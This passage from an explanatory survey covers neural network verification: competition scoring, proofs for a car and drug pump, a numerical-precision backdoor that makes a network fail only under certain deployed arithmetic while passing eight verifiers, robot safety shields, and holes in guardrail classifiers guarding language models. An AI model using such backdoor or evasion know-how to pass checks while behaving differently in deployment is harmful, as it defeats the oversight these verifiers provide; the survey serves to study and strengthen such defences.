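If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see which is right. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which strongly discourages guessing. In the regular track, which had 3,373 of the problems, the tools still gave 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early-stage tool, gave 955 of these, and its author attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one.

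Five tools had none, including Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It came second overall and solved 3,108 problems in the regular track, 56 fewer than the winner. So AI agents can already write a competitive verifier, though a clean record in a competition is evidence from testing and doesn't prove the verifier correct.

That record depends on somebody catching the mistakes. If every tool wrongly reported a proof, the organisers would normally be unable to tell. Some benchmarks therefore have known answers. One consists of networks built from logic puzzles, so that a network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution. Another contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods rarely find them, and the winner made its one mistake on that benchmark.

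On the vision transformer benchmark, for example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. It is hard to tell whether this is a real advance. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample, so false reports of proofs there would probably go undetected. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

Something similar happened in 2025 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. A tool called NNV reported 190 proofs, and the competition's winner received credit for 29 counterexamples. There were 200 problems, so at least 19 must have earned points for both a proof and a counterexample. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the competition with a tolerance of one millionth for rounding errors, NNV received 19 penalties and fell from first place on that benchmark to last.

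Most computer-produced mathematical proofs have less of this problem because a small separate program can check them. Neural network verifiers usually report only a verdict. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until the tools produce them, anyone relying on a verified network has to trust the whole verifier and the numerical software it uses.

### How far this is from language models

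VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters. Language models with a trillion parameters are now available for download, which makes them about 7,000 times larger. But parameter counts make the gap look smaller than it is. VGG16 is an image classifier made of fairly simple operations, whereas language models are transformers, which contain operations that are harder to bound. The competition's vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters in two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component, layer normalisation, with another. A trillion-parameter model is some 14 million times larger. (Another benchmark includes bigger networks with transformer parts, but only five input numbers vary.)

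It is also unclear what one would prove. For an image, a specification can allow every pixel to change slightly. Nobody has an equally simple description of all the ways to reword a sentence.

The safeNLP benchmark is one attempt. Its networks are meant to recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The designers generated many rewordings of a sentence, converted them all, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained the results. A successful proof shows that the small network gives every point in the box the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample is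 a list of numbers and may not correspond to any sentence.

For now, whole-network proofs are most useful for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as a controller or a 32-unit module attached to a much larger robot model.

### From a network to a car

People who verify a car's controller usually want to know that the car stays on the road, not just that the controller's output is within a bound. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) connects these two properties with a language called Vehicle.

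An engineer writes the network's specification once in Vehicle. The software can turn it into a training objective, so that the network learns to meet it, and into questions for a verifier called Marabou. It can also export the specification to theorem provers, which are programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs. There the engineer proves the rest. The whole argument has the form

$$\psi(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{for every } f,\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f)))$$

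Here *N* is the network, ψ its specification, *S* the ordinary software around it, *W* a model of the physical world, and Φ the safety requirement for the whole system. The verifier proves the left half. The theorem prover proves the right half for every function that meets ψ, so it doesn't need to analyze the network's internals.

Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the controller sees the current and previous readings of a position sensor and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The wind can change by at most 1 unit per step, and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The specification ψ for a controller *f* is

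$$|f(s_n, s_{n-1}) + 2s_n - s_{n-1}| < 1.25 \quad\text{whenever } |s_n| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |s_{n-1}| \le 3.25$$

where $s_n$ is the sensor reading at step *n*. It looks arbitrary, but it is just what the safety proof needs.

Let $p_n$ be the car's true distance from the centre of the road. In one step the car moves by its velocity plus the wind. Before the next step, the controller changes the velocity by *f* and the wind changes by some amount *g*. The next movement is therefore the last movement plus *f* plus *g*:

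$$p_{n+1} = p_n + (p_n - p_{n-1}) + f + g$$

The specification makes *f* equal to $s_{n-1} - 2s_n$ plus an error *d* smaller than 1.25. Each sensor reading is the true position plus a sensor error *e*. Substituting both, all the positions cancel:

$$p_{n+1} = e_{n-1} - 2e_n + d + g$$

$$|p_{n+1}| < 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3$$

So the car is less than 3 units from the centre. Its next sensor reading is then less than 3.25, so the network's specification still applies at the next step and the same argument holds. Since the car starts in the centre, it stays within 3 units of it forever.

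The main advantage of this proof over more automatic tools is that it covers unlimited time. Those tools calculate which states the network and the machine could reach together over a limited period, and Daggitt and colleagues point out that they quickly become slower as the period gets longer.

The sum also leaves little margin. If the wind could change by 1.5 units in a step, the bound would become 3.5. The sensor might then read more than 3.25, where nobody has proved anything about the network, and the argument would no longer hold. The model also moves the car in discrete steps, which Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

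They completed this proof in four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Earlier work had joined the two halves by hand on paper, where a mismatch between the verifier's version of the specification and the theorem prover's could go unnoticed. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file and checks that the file hasn't changed. If engineers retrain the network, they have to verify ψ again, but they can keep the proof about the car. With a runtime filter like the one on the F-16, they don't have to verify the network again after retraining.

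Daggitt and colleagues say it isn't practical to put the network into the theorem prover as well and have one trusted program check everything. Earlier attempts had trouble scaling and supported only three kinds of operation, while the PyTorch format for networks has 3,500. Keeping the network outside means that anyone who relies on the theorem has to trust Vehicle's compiler and the network verifier as well as the theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues argue that mistranslation is unlikely because the language is so small. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the translation is correct.

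### A medical device that stays safe for unlimited time

The most ambitious example in the same paper is a medical device with a neural controller. This time the model is continuous, and differential equations describe how the system changes over time. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Rocq that the device stays safe for unlimited time. They believe this is the first such proof for a continuous system with a neural controller in a general-purpose theorem prover. Their technique also works for other systems whose safety property guarantees *exponential decay*, in which some quantity shrinks towards zero at least as fast as a curve like $e^{-kt}$.

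An invented drug pump, much simpler than a real one, shows how a fact about a network can lead to such a guarantee. Suppose the drug becomes dangerous above 10 mg per litre of blood. The patient's body removes 10% of the drug per hour, and the pump's network reads the level *c* and chooses *u*, the rate at which the pump raises it:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = u - 0.1c$$

A verifier proves one property of the network, that *u* is at most 0.8 whenever *c* is between 8 and 10. This is an easy problem, with one input and one output. Put into the equation, it gives

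$$\frac{dc}{dt} \le 0.8 - 0.1c = -0.1(c - 8)$$

Any excess above 8 therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-0.1t}$. A patient who starts at 10 is below 8.8 after ten hours, and one who starts below 10 never reaches 10, however long the pump runs. These conclusions require no other information about the network.

The proof takes a lot for granted about the patient, though:

- The drug mixes evenly and at once, so a single number describes its level.
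- The body removes a fixed share of it per hour, and that share is 10%.
- The patient gets the drug from no other source.
- The pump measures the level continuously and without error, and acts on it immediately.

Someone with poor kidneys might remove only 6% of the drug per hour. At a level of 10 mg per litre, that person's body removes 0.6 mg per litre per hour, while the pump may still add 0.8. The level keeps rising into the dangerous range even though the network meets its specification throughout.

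An engineer can weaken the assumption to say only that the patient removes at least 8% per hour. The same property of the network still keeps the level at or below 10, because at 10 the body then removes at least as much as the pump adds. But only medical data can show how many patients fall below 8%. The paper's theorem about the device likewise covers only patients whose bodies follow the model's equations.

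### Ideal and deployed arithmetic

Even a correct proof about a network may not apply to the network that actually runs. Verifiers usually prove statements about networks that calculate with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 64-bit format, the integers above $2^{53}$ are too large to store individually, and $2^{53} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{53}$. Therefore

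$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

The binary-search bug had a similar cause, but here the order of addition can also vary. A graphics processor splits a sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs it processes together, and that can even change from run to run.

With ordinary networks the differences are usually tiny. Szász and colleagues studied how someone could exploit them deliberately. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and added a few neurons that detect how the computer is doing its arithmetic. One detector adds up 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it. In that order the result is 512. If the computer starts with the huge number, each 1 is lost in rounding and the result is 0. When the computer does the arithmetic in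 the way the detector was built to detect, the added neurons make the network give wrong answers.

The altered networks worked as intended. One of them, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time on the same processor. Another network failed with 32-bit numbers but worked normally with 64-bit ones.

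Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers, including two whose methods are part of α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the backdoor that depended on numerical precision and the one that counts to 512, although the researchers could not trigger the second in any of the eight computing environments they tried. All eight found the easiest backdoor. Four found one of medium difficulty, which Szász and colleagues attributed to luck.

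A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a proof of something false. Most of these tools are sound for the ideal network, and several handle their own rounding errors carefully. Szász and colleagues proved that this isn't enough, because if a computer may add numbers in any order, some sums can fall outside the range that the standard methods calculate. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic wouldn't help, since it would still be examining the ideal network.

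Developers are unlikely to plant a backdoor in their own device, and for an honestly trained network a safety margin should deal with most of the problem. In the car example, the engineers could prove that the controller's error stays below 1.2 instead of 1.25, leaving 0.05 for rounding, provided they can show that rounding never adds more than that. But many developers use networks that someone else trained, and no margin helps against a network built to behave differently once deployed.

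People who build verifiers have begun to take the arithmetic that deployed networks use more seriously. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the specification on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not seen in earlier competitions. The organisers of the 2026 competition, several of whom also develop verifiers, responded by checking every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. They describe this as a compromise, because the reference calculation is itself rounded and may differ from the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier that Szász and colleagues didn't test, described it in 2025 as sound for floating-point numbers. In 2026 they limited that claim to ordinary processors, excluding graphics processors.

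Szász and colleagues describe when the problem can be solved, though they don't offer a verifier that solves it. If the deployed computer always does the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, and its bounds will then cover the real outputs. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. Following the exact order ties the proof to one set-up. Engineers who change the processor, the library or the number of inputs per batch would have to check that the order is still the same and, if it isn't, verify the network again.

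## A small verified module at the output of a robot foundation model

A robot that follows instructions such as "go to the red circle" usually runs on a *foundation model*, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. No current verifier can handle a network of that size. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) therefore split the robot's software into a large network and a small one, and verify only the small one. They call the design FEARL.

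The large network turns camera images and the instruction into a short list of numbers, the *context vector*. In one version, the large network is SmolVLA, a *vision-language-action model* (one that maps images and language to robot actions) with about 256 million parameters, and the context vector has 16 numbers. The small network, called the safety module, combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors and picks the action. It has two layers of 32 units, or about 2,000 parameters.

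The indoor robot's simple sensor is a LiDAR, a laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions across the 180 degrees ahead. Every quarter of a second, the module chooses whether to turn left, turn right or go forward. The specification has five rules. One forbids going forward when the three middle rays all read 20 centimetres or less. The other four forbid going forward, or turning towards the obstacle, when rays on one side are that short. A distance reading is enough to know that driving forward would hit something, though a robot may need vision and language to know which object to approach.

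### Why the rules must hold for every context vector

Nobody can predict which context vectors the large network will produce, so the specification covers all of them:

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{action}(s, z) \notin U \quad\text{for every } z \in [-1, 1]^d$$

Here *s* is the set of sensor readings, *R* the readings to which a rule applies, *U* the actions the rule forbids, and *z* a context vector of *d* numbers.

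A made-up module with one distance sensor and one context number shows how this can work. Suppose it goes forward when

$$5s + z - 2.5 > 0$$

and turns otherwise, with *s* in metres. At half a metre from an obstacle, the context number alone decides. At 20 centimetres or less, the left-hand side is at most 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the module turns whatever *z* is. It makes no difference whether the large network has misread the instruction, hallucinated an open door or come under an attacker's control.

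The argument depends on the limits on *z*. If *z* could reach 2, the sum at 20 centimetres would be 0.5 and the robot would drive into the obstacle. FEARL therefore passes the large network's output through a function that returns only values between −1 and 1.

The large network still determines everything the rules leave open, so if it misinterprets the instruction, the robot will move safely but go to the wrong circle.

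### Searching for certified regions

A trained module will rarely satisfy its rules on every input. Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 controllers to steer around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and picked the best five (*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). None of the five collided in 100 trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs that would cause a collision. The researchers checked hundreds of controllers this way and found none that was safe on all inputs.

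It is more useful to find out *where* a controller is safe. FEARL does this with an extended version of ε-ProVe, a method from Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. It treats the possible inputs as a box with one dimension per number, which makes 27 dimensions for the indoor robot with SmolVLA. The search then works as follows:

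1. Draw random points in the box and run the network on each.
2. If every point is safe, accept the box as certified. If every point is unsafe, reject it.
3. If the results are mixed, cut the box in half and start again with each half.

FEARL draws 3,500 points per box and makes at most 20 successive cuts. Any box that is still mixed after that counts as uncertified.

The method never bounds what the network does between the sampled points, so this is not a proof in the sense of the previous section. It is closer to testing, and the arithmetic is the same as for a clean test record. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random points all miss the unsafe part is less than

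$$0.995^{3500} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

A search may accept thousands of boxes, and each one adds to the chance of an error. With 4,000 boxes, the total chance is about 0.01%. This matches the guarantee that Corsi, Kim and Fox state for their simulations, which is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks the rules (the false-positive rate). Sampling is easier and more thorough than test-driving a robot, because the inputs are only numbers and a computer can try combinations that the robot would hardly ever encounter.

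An exact verifier could remove the 0.5%. Corsi, Amir and colleagues used one to recheck the sampled regions in their two-dimensional world, which took about two hours per controller. They skipped this step for robot navigation to save time. Corsi, Kim and Fox describe only the sampling. Their module has only 64 hidden neurons, far fewer than the ACAS Xu networks, so exact proofs may well be feasible. The number of boxes could be an obstacle, though. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) reports that ε-ProVe often produces so many small boxes that it can run out of memory.

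### A shield for the rest

When an input falls outside the certified regions, a shield checks the module's action against the rules and replaces it if it breaks them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for learned controllers. The paper describes two kinds: one gives the controller only safe actions to choose from, and the other corrects unsafe actions after the controller chooses them. FEARL uses the second kind.

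Corsi, Amir and colleagues ran their shield only in uncertified regions to save time. The shield had 1,000 logical formulas to check, and running it at every step made the two-dimensional task 31 to 40 times slower. Limiting it to uncertified regions reduced the slowdown to between 13 and 22 times. In robot navigation, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times.

That reason is much weaker for FEARL. Its indoor shield only compares 11 distances with a threshold, which takes negligible computation compared with running a 256-million-parameter model. This comparison may even be faster than checking whether the input lies in one of thousands of boxes. An always-on shield would also catch violations hidden in the 0.5%, and it would never change an action where the certificate is correct.

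Corsi, Kim and Fox also argue that engineers can use a certificate to see, before deployment, how much of the input space the module already handles safely, which helps them decide whether to train it further. This is a good reason to compute certified regions, but it doesn't justify turning the shield off inside them.

A shield also needs a safe action to offer. If obstacles are within 20 centimetres on both sides of the indoor robot, the rules forbid its only actions, which are turning left, turning right and going forward. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal check for this problem. One of the paper's shields never ran out of permitted actions in 500 test episodes, yet the check showed that it could. Adding a "stop" action would solve the problem for a slow robot among stationary obstacles.

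### How much the 0.5% matters

An error in 0.5% of the certified volume does not mean an error 0.5% of the time, because a robot visits some inputs far more often than others. Corsi, Kim and Fox prove that the share of time steps on which the shielded robot breaks a rule is at most

$$\beta \le \rho \times D \times \mu$$

Here ρ is the false-positive rate, μ is the certified share of the input space, and *D* is the peak visit density, which measures how much more often than average the robot visits the most crowded part of the input space. With the custom-built large network, the search certified 78.9% of the indoor robot's input space. If the robot visits all inputs evenly, *D* is 1 and

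$$\beta \le 0.005 \times 1 \times 0.789 \approx 0.4\%$$

That is about two steps in a 500-step episode. If the robot visits some inputs 50 times as densely as the average, the bound rises to about 20%, or 100 steps.

A factor of 50 is plausible, since *D* is at least 50 if just one number in the context vector always stays within the same 2% of its range. In this version, three of those numbers identify the target, with one switched on and the other two off, so the real inputs cluster around a few values. *D* could easily be large enough to push the bound above 100%, which would make it uninformative.

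The rules also apply to a very small part of the input space. Each ray can read anything from 0 to 3 metres, so two rays are both under 20 centimetres in only (0.2/3)², or about 0.4%, of the possible readings. As written, the five rules together cover less than 1% of the space. An allowance of 0.4% could therefore contain a large share of the inputs on which a violation is possible. Such readings are also much more common in a real room than in the input space as a whole, because a nearby wall blocks several rays at once.

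The exceptions also weaken the claim about context vectors. The 0.5% covers sensor readings and context together, so some certified inputs may combine a close obstacle with a context vector that makes the module drive the robot into it. The large network is unlikely to produce such a vector by accident, but an attacker who controls the network could search for one.

### Results in simulation

Corsi, Kim and Fox tested four set-ups. The first, the playground, is a flat arena where the rules keep a disc away from the edges. The second and third use the same indoor robot, a wheeled Stretch 2, with different large networks. The fourth uses an outdoor robot, a four-legged Unitree GO2, which must stay inside a 16-metre square.

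| Set-up | Certified volume | Search time | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom network | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |
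| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% |

The success rates without a shield show that a robot can still learn its task when a tiny network makes the final decision, which was not obvious beforehand. The zeros are weaker evidence because they come from only 100 test episodes. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is higher than any of the corresponding rates without a shield.

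With SmolVLA, the shield cut the violation rate from 2.7% to zero but lowered the success rate by almost 12 percentage points, even though it changed only about one action in 90. The robot probably got stuck. If the module keeps choosing to go forward and the shield keeps turning the robot away, the two can alternate until time runs out.

Kim and colleagues saw this happen with a controller whose LiDAR data they had withheld. Without a shield, it reached the target 22% of the time and collided the other 78%. A collision shield raised success to only 40%, because the robot often moved back and forth until the episode ended. Adding a rule against repeating the same action in the same place raised success to 47%, and choosing the permitted turn closest to the controller's own choice raised it to 69%. FEARL's robot has only three actions, so choosing the closest turn would not help it much, but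 the rule against repeating actions might.

Certified volume was a poor guide to how often the shield had to override the robot. The SmolVLA version had a larger certified region than the custom one but needed about nine times as many overrides. Corsi, Kim and Fox also prove a bound on how much a shield can reduce performance, but it is far too loose to be useful here. Even if the robot visits inputs evenly, the bound allows the SmolVLA version to lose 44 times the highest possible reward for an episode.

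### Eighteen runs on a real robot

The researchers then ran a version of the indoor system on a physical Stretch 2 in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, without retraining it. This version used the written instruction, a position tracker and the LiDAR, but no overhead image. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times (61.1%) and never collided. Without the shield, it reached the goal equally often but collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8%).

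The shield probably helped. If it had made no difference, all five collisions would have occurred in the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time. But 18 shielded runs without a collision are too few to show that collisions are rare, because the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 15%.

In one failure, the position tracker reported the wrong location and the robot lost its way. It still avoided obstacles, as designed, because the collision rules use only the LiDAR.

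The shield overrode 7.8% of actions on the real robot, far more than in any of the simulations. That makes the shield more important than the certificate in this experiment, and the certificate was also weaker. The search certified 77.1% of the input space, using only 100 points per box to save time. Corsi, Kim and Fox report a false-positive rate of at most 0.5% with 97.6% confidence, but for a single box the formula from Marzari and colleagues gives

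$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

Reaching 97.6% confidence for one box takes about 740 points. At the same confidence, 100 points support only an upper bound of 3.7% on the false-positive rate. The published figure is too optimistic unless the extended search allows a tighter calculation.

### What the sensors miss

Everything so far assumes that the LiDAR readings are right. Corsi, Kim and Fox say that the guarantee holds on the real robot as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated, but calibration alone does not ensure that the readings are right.

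The robot's LiDAR scans a single horizontal plane, so it can miss a table top above the plane or a low object beneath it. The 11 directions are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 centimetres at a distance of 20 centimetres, wide enough for a chair leg to fit between two rays. Even if one ray hits the leg, that alone is not enough to trigger a rule, because each rule as written requires at least two short rays. Kim and colleagues had a few collisions despite their shield and attributed them to too few LiDAR directions.

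When a direction has no valid reading, for example because a shiny surface reflected the laser away, the software enters 3 metres, the maximum range. A mirror could then look like open space, as in the warehouse cart example. Entering zero would be safer, but the robot would stop or turn for obstacles that are not there.

The outdoor robot's rules depend on its position and heading instead of LiDAR readings. Position tracking failed in the indoor test, and the same fault outdoors could take the robot across the boundary without the shield detecting a violation.

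FEARL's rules also cover only one step ahead, whereas the F-16's filter simulates a whole backup turn. The indoor robot moves about 6 centimetres per step, so a 20-centimetre threshold gives it time to avoid a wall. A person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 centimetres in the same step. The rules don't account for how obstacles move, so a robot that obeyed them perfectly could still be in the person's way.

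Richer sensing can help with some of this. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter around a complete vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. The filter builds a three-dimensional map from depth sensors and uses barrier functions, as on the F-16, to protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. In 1,600 simulated runs among obstacles, the filter raised the share without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The theorem guarantees no collisions if its assumptions hold. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the sensors never detected, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk of the simulator. Moving hazards are harder still. A simpler filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reduced collisions from 66% to 27%.

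### Hazards that need understanding

Some hazards do not show up as a distance. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of a robot that puts a glass cup too close to the edge of a table. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a 2026 position paper, divides robot safety into physical constraints, decisions that suit the situation, and behavior that matches what people intend and expect. FEARL's rules address only the physical constraints. This matters because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, as Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues note in *Beyond alignment* (2026). A robot tricked into delivering a dangerous object can do so without bumping into anything.

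One way to cover more hazards is to let a large model identify them. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a safety layer that uses a vision-language model to name the most important obstacle, finds it in the camera image, and keeps the robot's gripper away from it with a barrier function. The model can take the task into account, so that the robot does not avoid the object it is supposed to pick up. But the theorem assumes that the model has named the right obstacle, so safety again depends on a large network, which FEARL was designed to avoid. When Wilkinson and colleagues retested AEGIS and gave it the correct obstacle names, only 73.0% of runs were free of collisions, so perception was not the only difficulty.

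Another option is to train the filter itself to recognise hazards that people describe in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that such filters reduced collisions, but that robots still collided in 46% to 72% of runs on the grabbing and wiping tasks when the filters had to judge danger from images.

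## Formal guarantees for the classifiers that guard language models

Companies that deploy language models also use trained filters, called *guardrail classifiers*, to catch hazards that people can describe only in words. A classifier reads a user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and computes a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the text. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless text that is blocked.

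The evidence for the classifiers that guard language models comes from testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system and evaluates it by how long human red-teamers take to find a serious vulnerability and how often it refuses ordinary traffic. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, object that such tests cover only the attacks someone has tried, and they try to prove a property of the classifier instead.

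### Why text is harder than images

Small pixel changes work as a specification because the result is always still an image and looks much the same to a person. Text has no equivalent, because there is nothing halfway between two words, adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged.

One way round this is to list the permitted changes. *S-GBT* (2026) gives each word in a sentence a fixed list of synonyms and aims to certify that the classifier's label stays the same whichever words, and however many, someone replaces with their synonyms. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms for each word has $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, variants, which is too many to test, and every variant is made of real words. But the set contains no sentence with a different structure, and people trying to get past a guardrail can write whatever they like.

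The safeNLP benchmark instead draws boxes around sentences in numerical form. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how well this works for two small classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. With a tiny cube around each known sentence, verification succeeded for 89% of the cubes for the first classifier and 98% for the second. However, the cubes contained only 2% of the automatically generated variants of the sentences for the first classifier and 0.09% (10 of 11,209) for the second. A single large box for each classifier contained 51% and 37% of the variants respectively, but verification failed for both boxes.

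Boxes drawn around several rewordings of the same sentence did better on both measures, but they can still contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message whose writer likes chatting to humans and asks "are you one?". In one rewording, the writer asks whether the reader enjoys conversation, which is no longer a question about being human. If that sentence falls in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as one.

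### Scoring a whole region at once

Kezins and colleagues also work with boxes, but they leave most of the network out of the proof. A large transformer turns the text into a list of *d* numbers, *x*. The last step of the classifier, called the head, turns this list into a score:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant called the bias, and σ is the *sigmoid* function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid always rises as its input rises, the score in a region is lowest where $z = w \cdot x + b$ is lowest.

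For a box, finding that point is easy. If each $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, each term of the sum can take its lowest value independently of the others. A term with a positive weight is lowest at $l_i$, and one with a negative weight is lowest at $u_i$:

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the threshold τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the *d* numbers, without the splitting that whole-network verifiers need.

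With centre $c$ and half-widths $r_i$, the same formula becomes

$$z_{\min} = w \cdot c + b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|\, r_i$$

In a two-dimensional example, the classifier has weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, and the box is centred at (1, 0), where *z* is 2.5. Half-widths of 0.3 and 0.2 lower *z* by at most 0.6 + 0.2, so $z_{\min}$ is 1.7 and the lowest score is about 0.85. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the box is certified. Half-widths of 1.2 and 0.5 lower *z* by up to 2.9. The worst corner, (−0.2, 0.5), then has *z* = −0.4 and a score of about 0.40, which is below the threshold, so the box has a hole.

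To decide where to put the boxes, Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 harmful examples from Toxigen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech, through each classifier and recorded *x*. They rotated the axes to fit the data, which leaves the scores unchanged if the weights are rotated in the same way. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the points. They also tried grouping the points into clusters and drawing a box around each one.

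### A hole in every box

They trained and tested three classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model has 8 billion parameters, far more than any network in the verification competition. Verification is possible at this size because the proof covers only the head. Both the single boxes and the sets of clustered boxes had holes for all three classifiers.

For the single boxes, this result did not require a verifier. Each box contains all 10,000 known harmful examples, and the lowest scores among them were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, well below every threshold in the study. Running the classifier on the examples is enough to find failures, and each one is an actual text.

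The clustered boxes are harder to interpret. Kezins and colleagues cite the low-scoring examples as evidence that the holes are real, but the clustering method can leave outliers out of every cluster, so a hole may be an empty corner of a box, far from any harmful text.

A box with thousands of dimensions has many corners where no data lie. Llama's *x* has 4,096 numbers. Suppose they varied independently by the same amount and had equal weights, and the box extended three standard deviations each way. At the worst corner, all 4,096 numbers are at their least favourable extreme, and *z* is 3 × √4096 = 192 of its own standard deviations below its average. Almost no classifier, however good, could pass a test that includes that corner. Real weights and spreads are uneven, so the true figure will differ, but the problem remains.

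The researchers' third method avoids these corners by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the harmful points. It then calculates what share of the mixture scores above the threshold. For a single Gaussian with mean $\mu_z$ and standard deviation $\sigma_z$ along *z*, the share is

$$P(f > \tau) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - \mu_z}{\sigma_z}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the two-dimensional example, let the larger box extend two standard deviations each way. The box has a hole, yet the classifier flags about 98% of the distribution.

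| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful test examples caught | Harmless test examples blocked | Share of the mixture flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 80% |

The test columns come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, which the researchers also used to choose the thresholds. BERT's full coverage looks much less impressive given its false-positive rate of 59%.

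The accuracy of the last column depends on how well the fitted mixture matches the examples. BERT's mixture had one Gaussian, so the 55% depends only on the average and spread of *z* over the harmful examples, and it means the average was about an eighth of a standard deviation above the threshold. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had too few examples to fit all the correlations among 4,096 numbers, so they had to ignore those correlations. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples each classifier flags would be simpler and wouldn't assume a distribution, but they don't report that count.

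### Whether harmful prompts land in the boxes

A certified box is useful only if new harmful prompts fall inside it. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 harmful examples and tested them on 100 others. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the new examples, but Llama's contained only 23%. Clustering raised Llama's figure to at most 28%.

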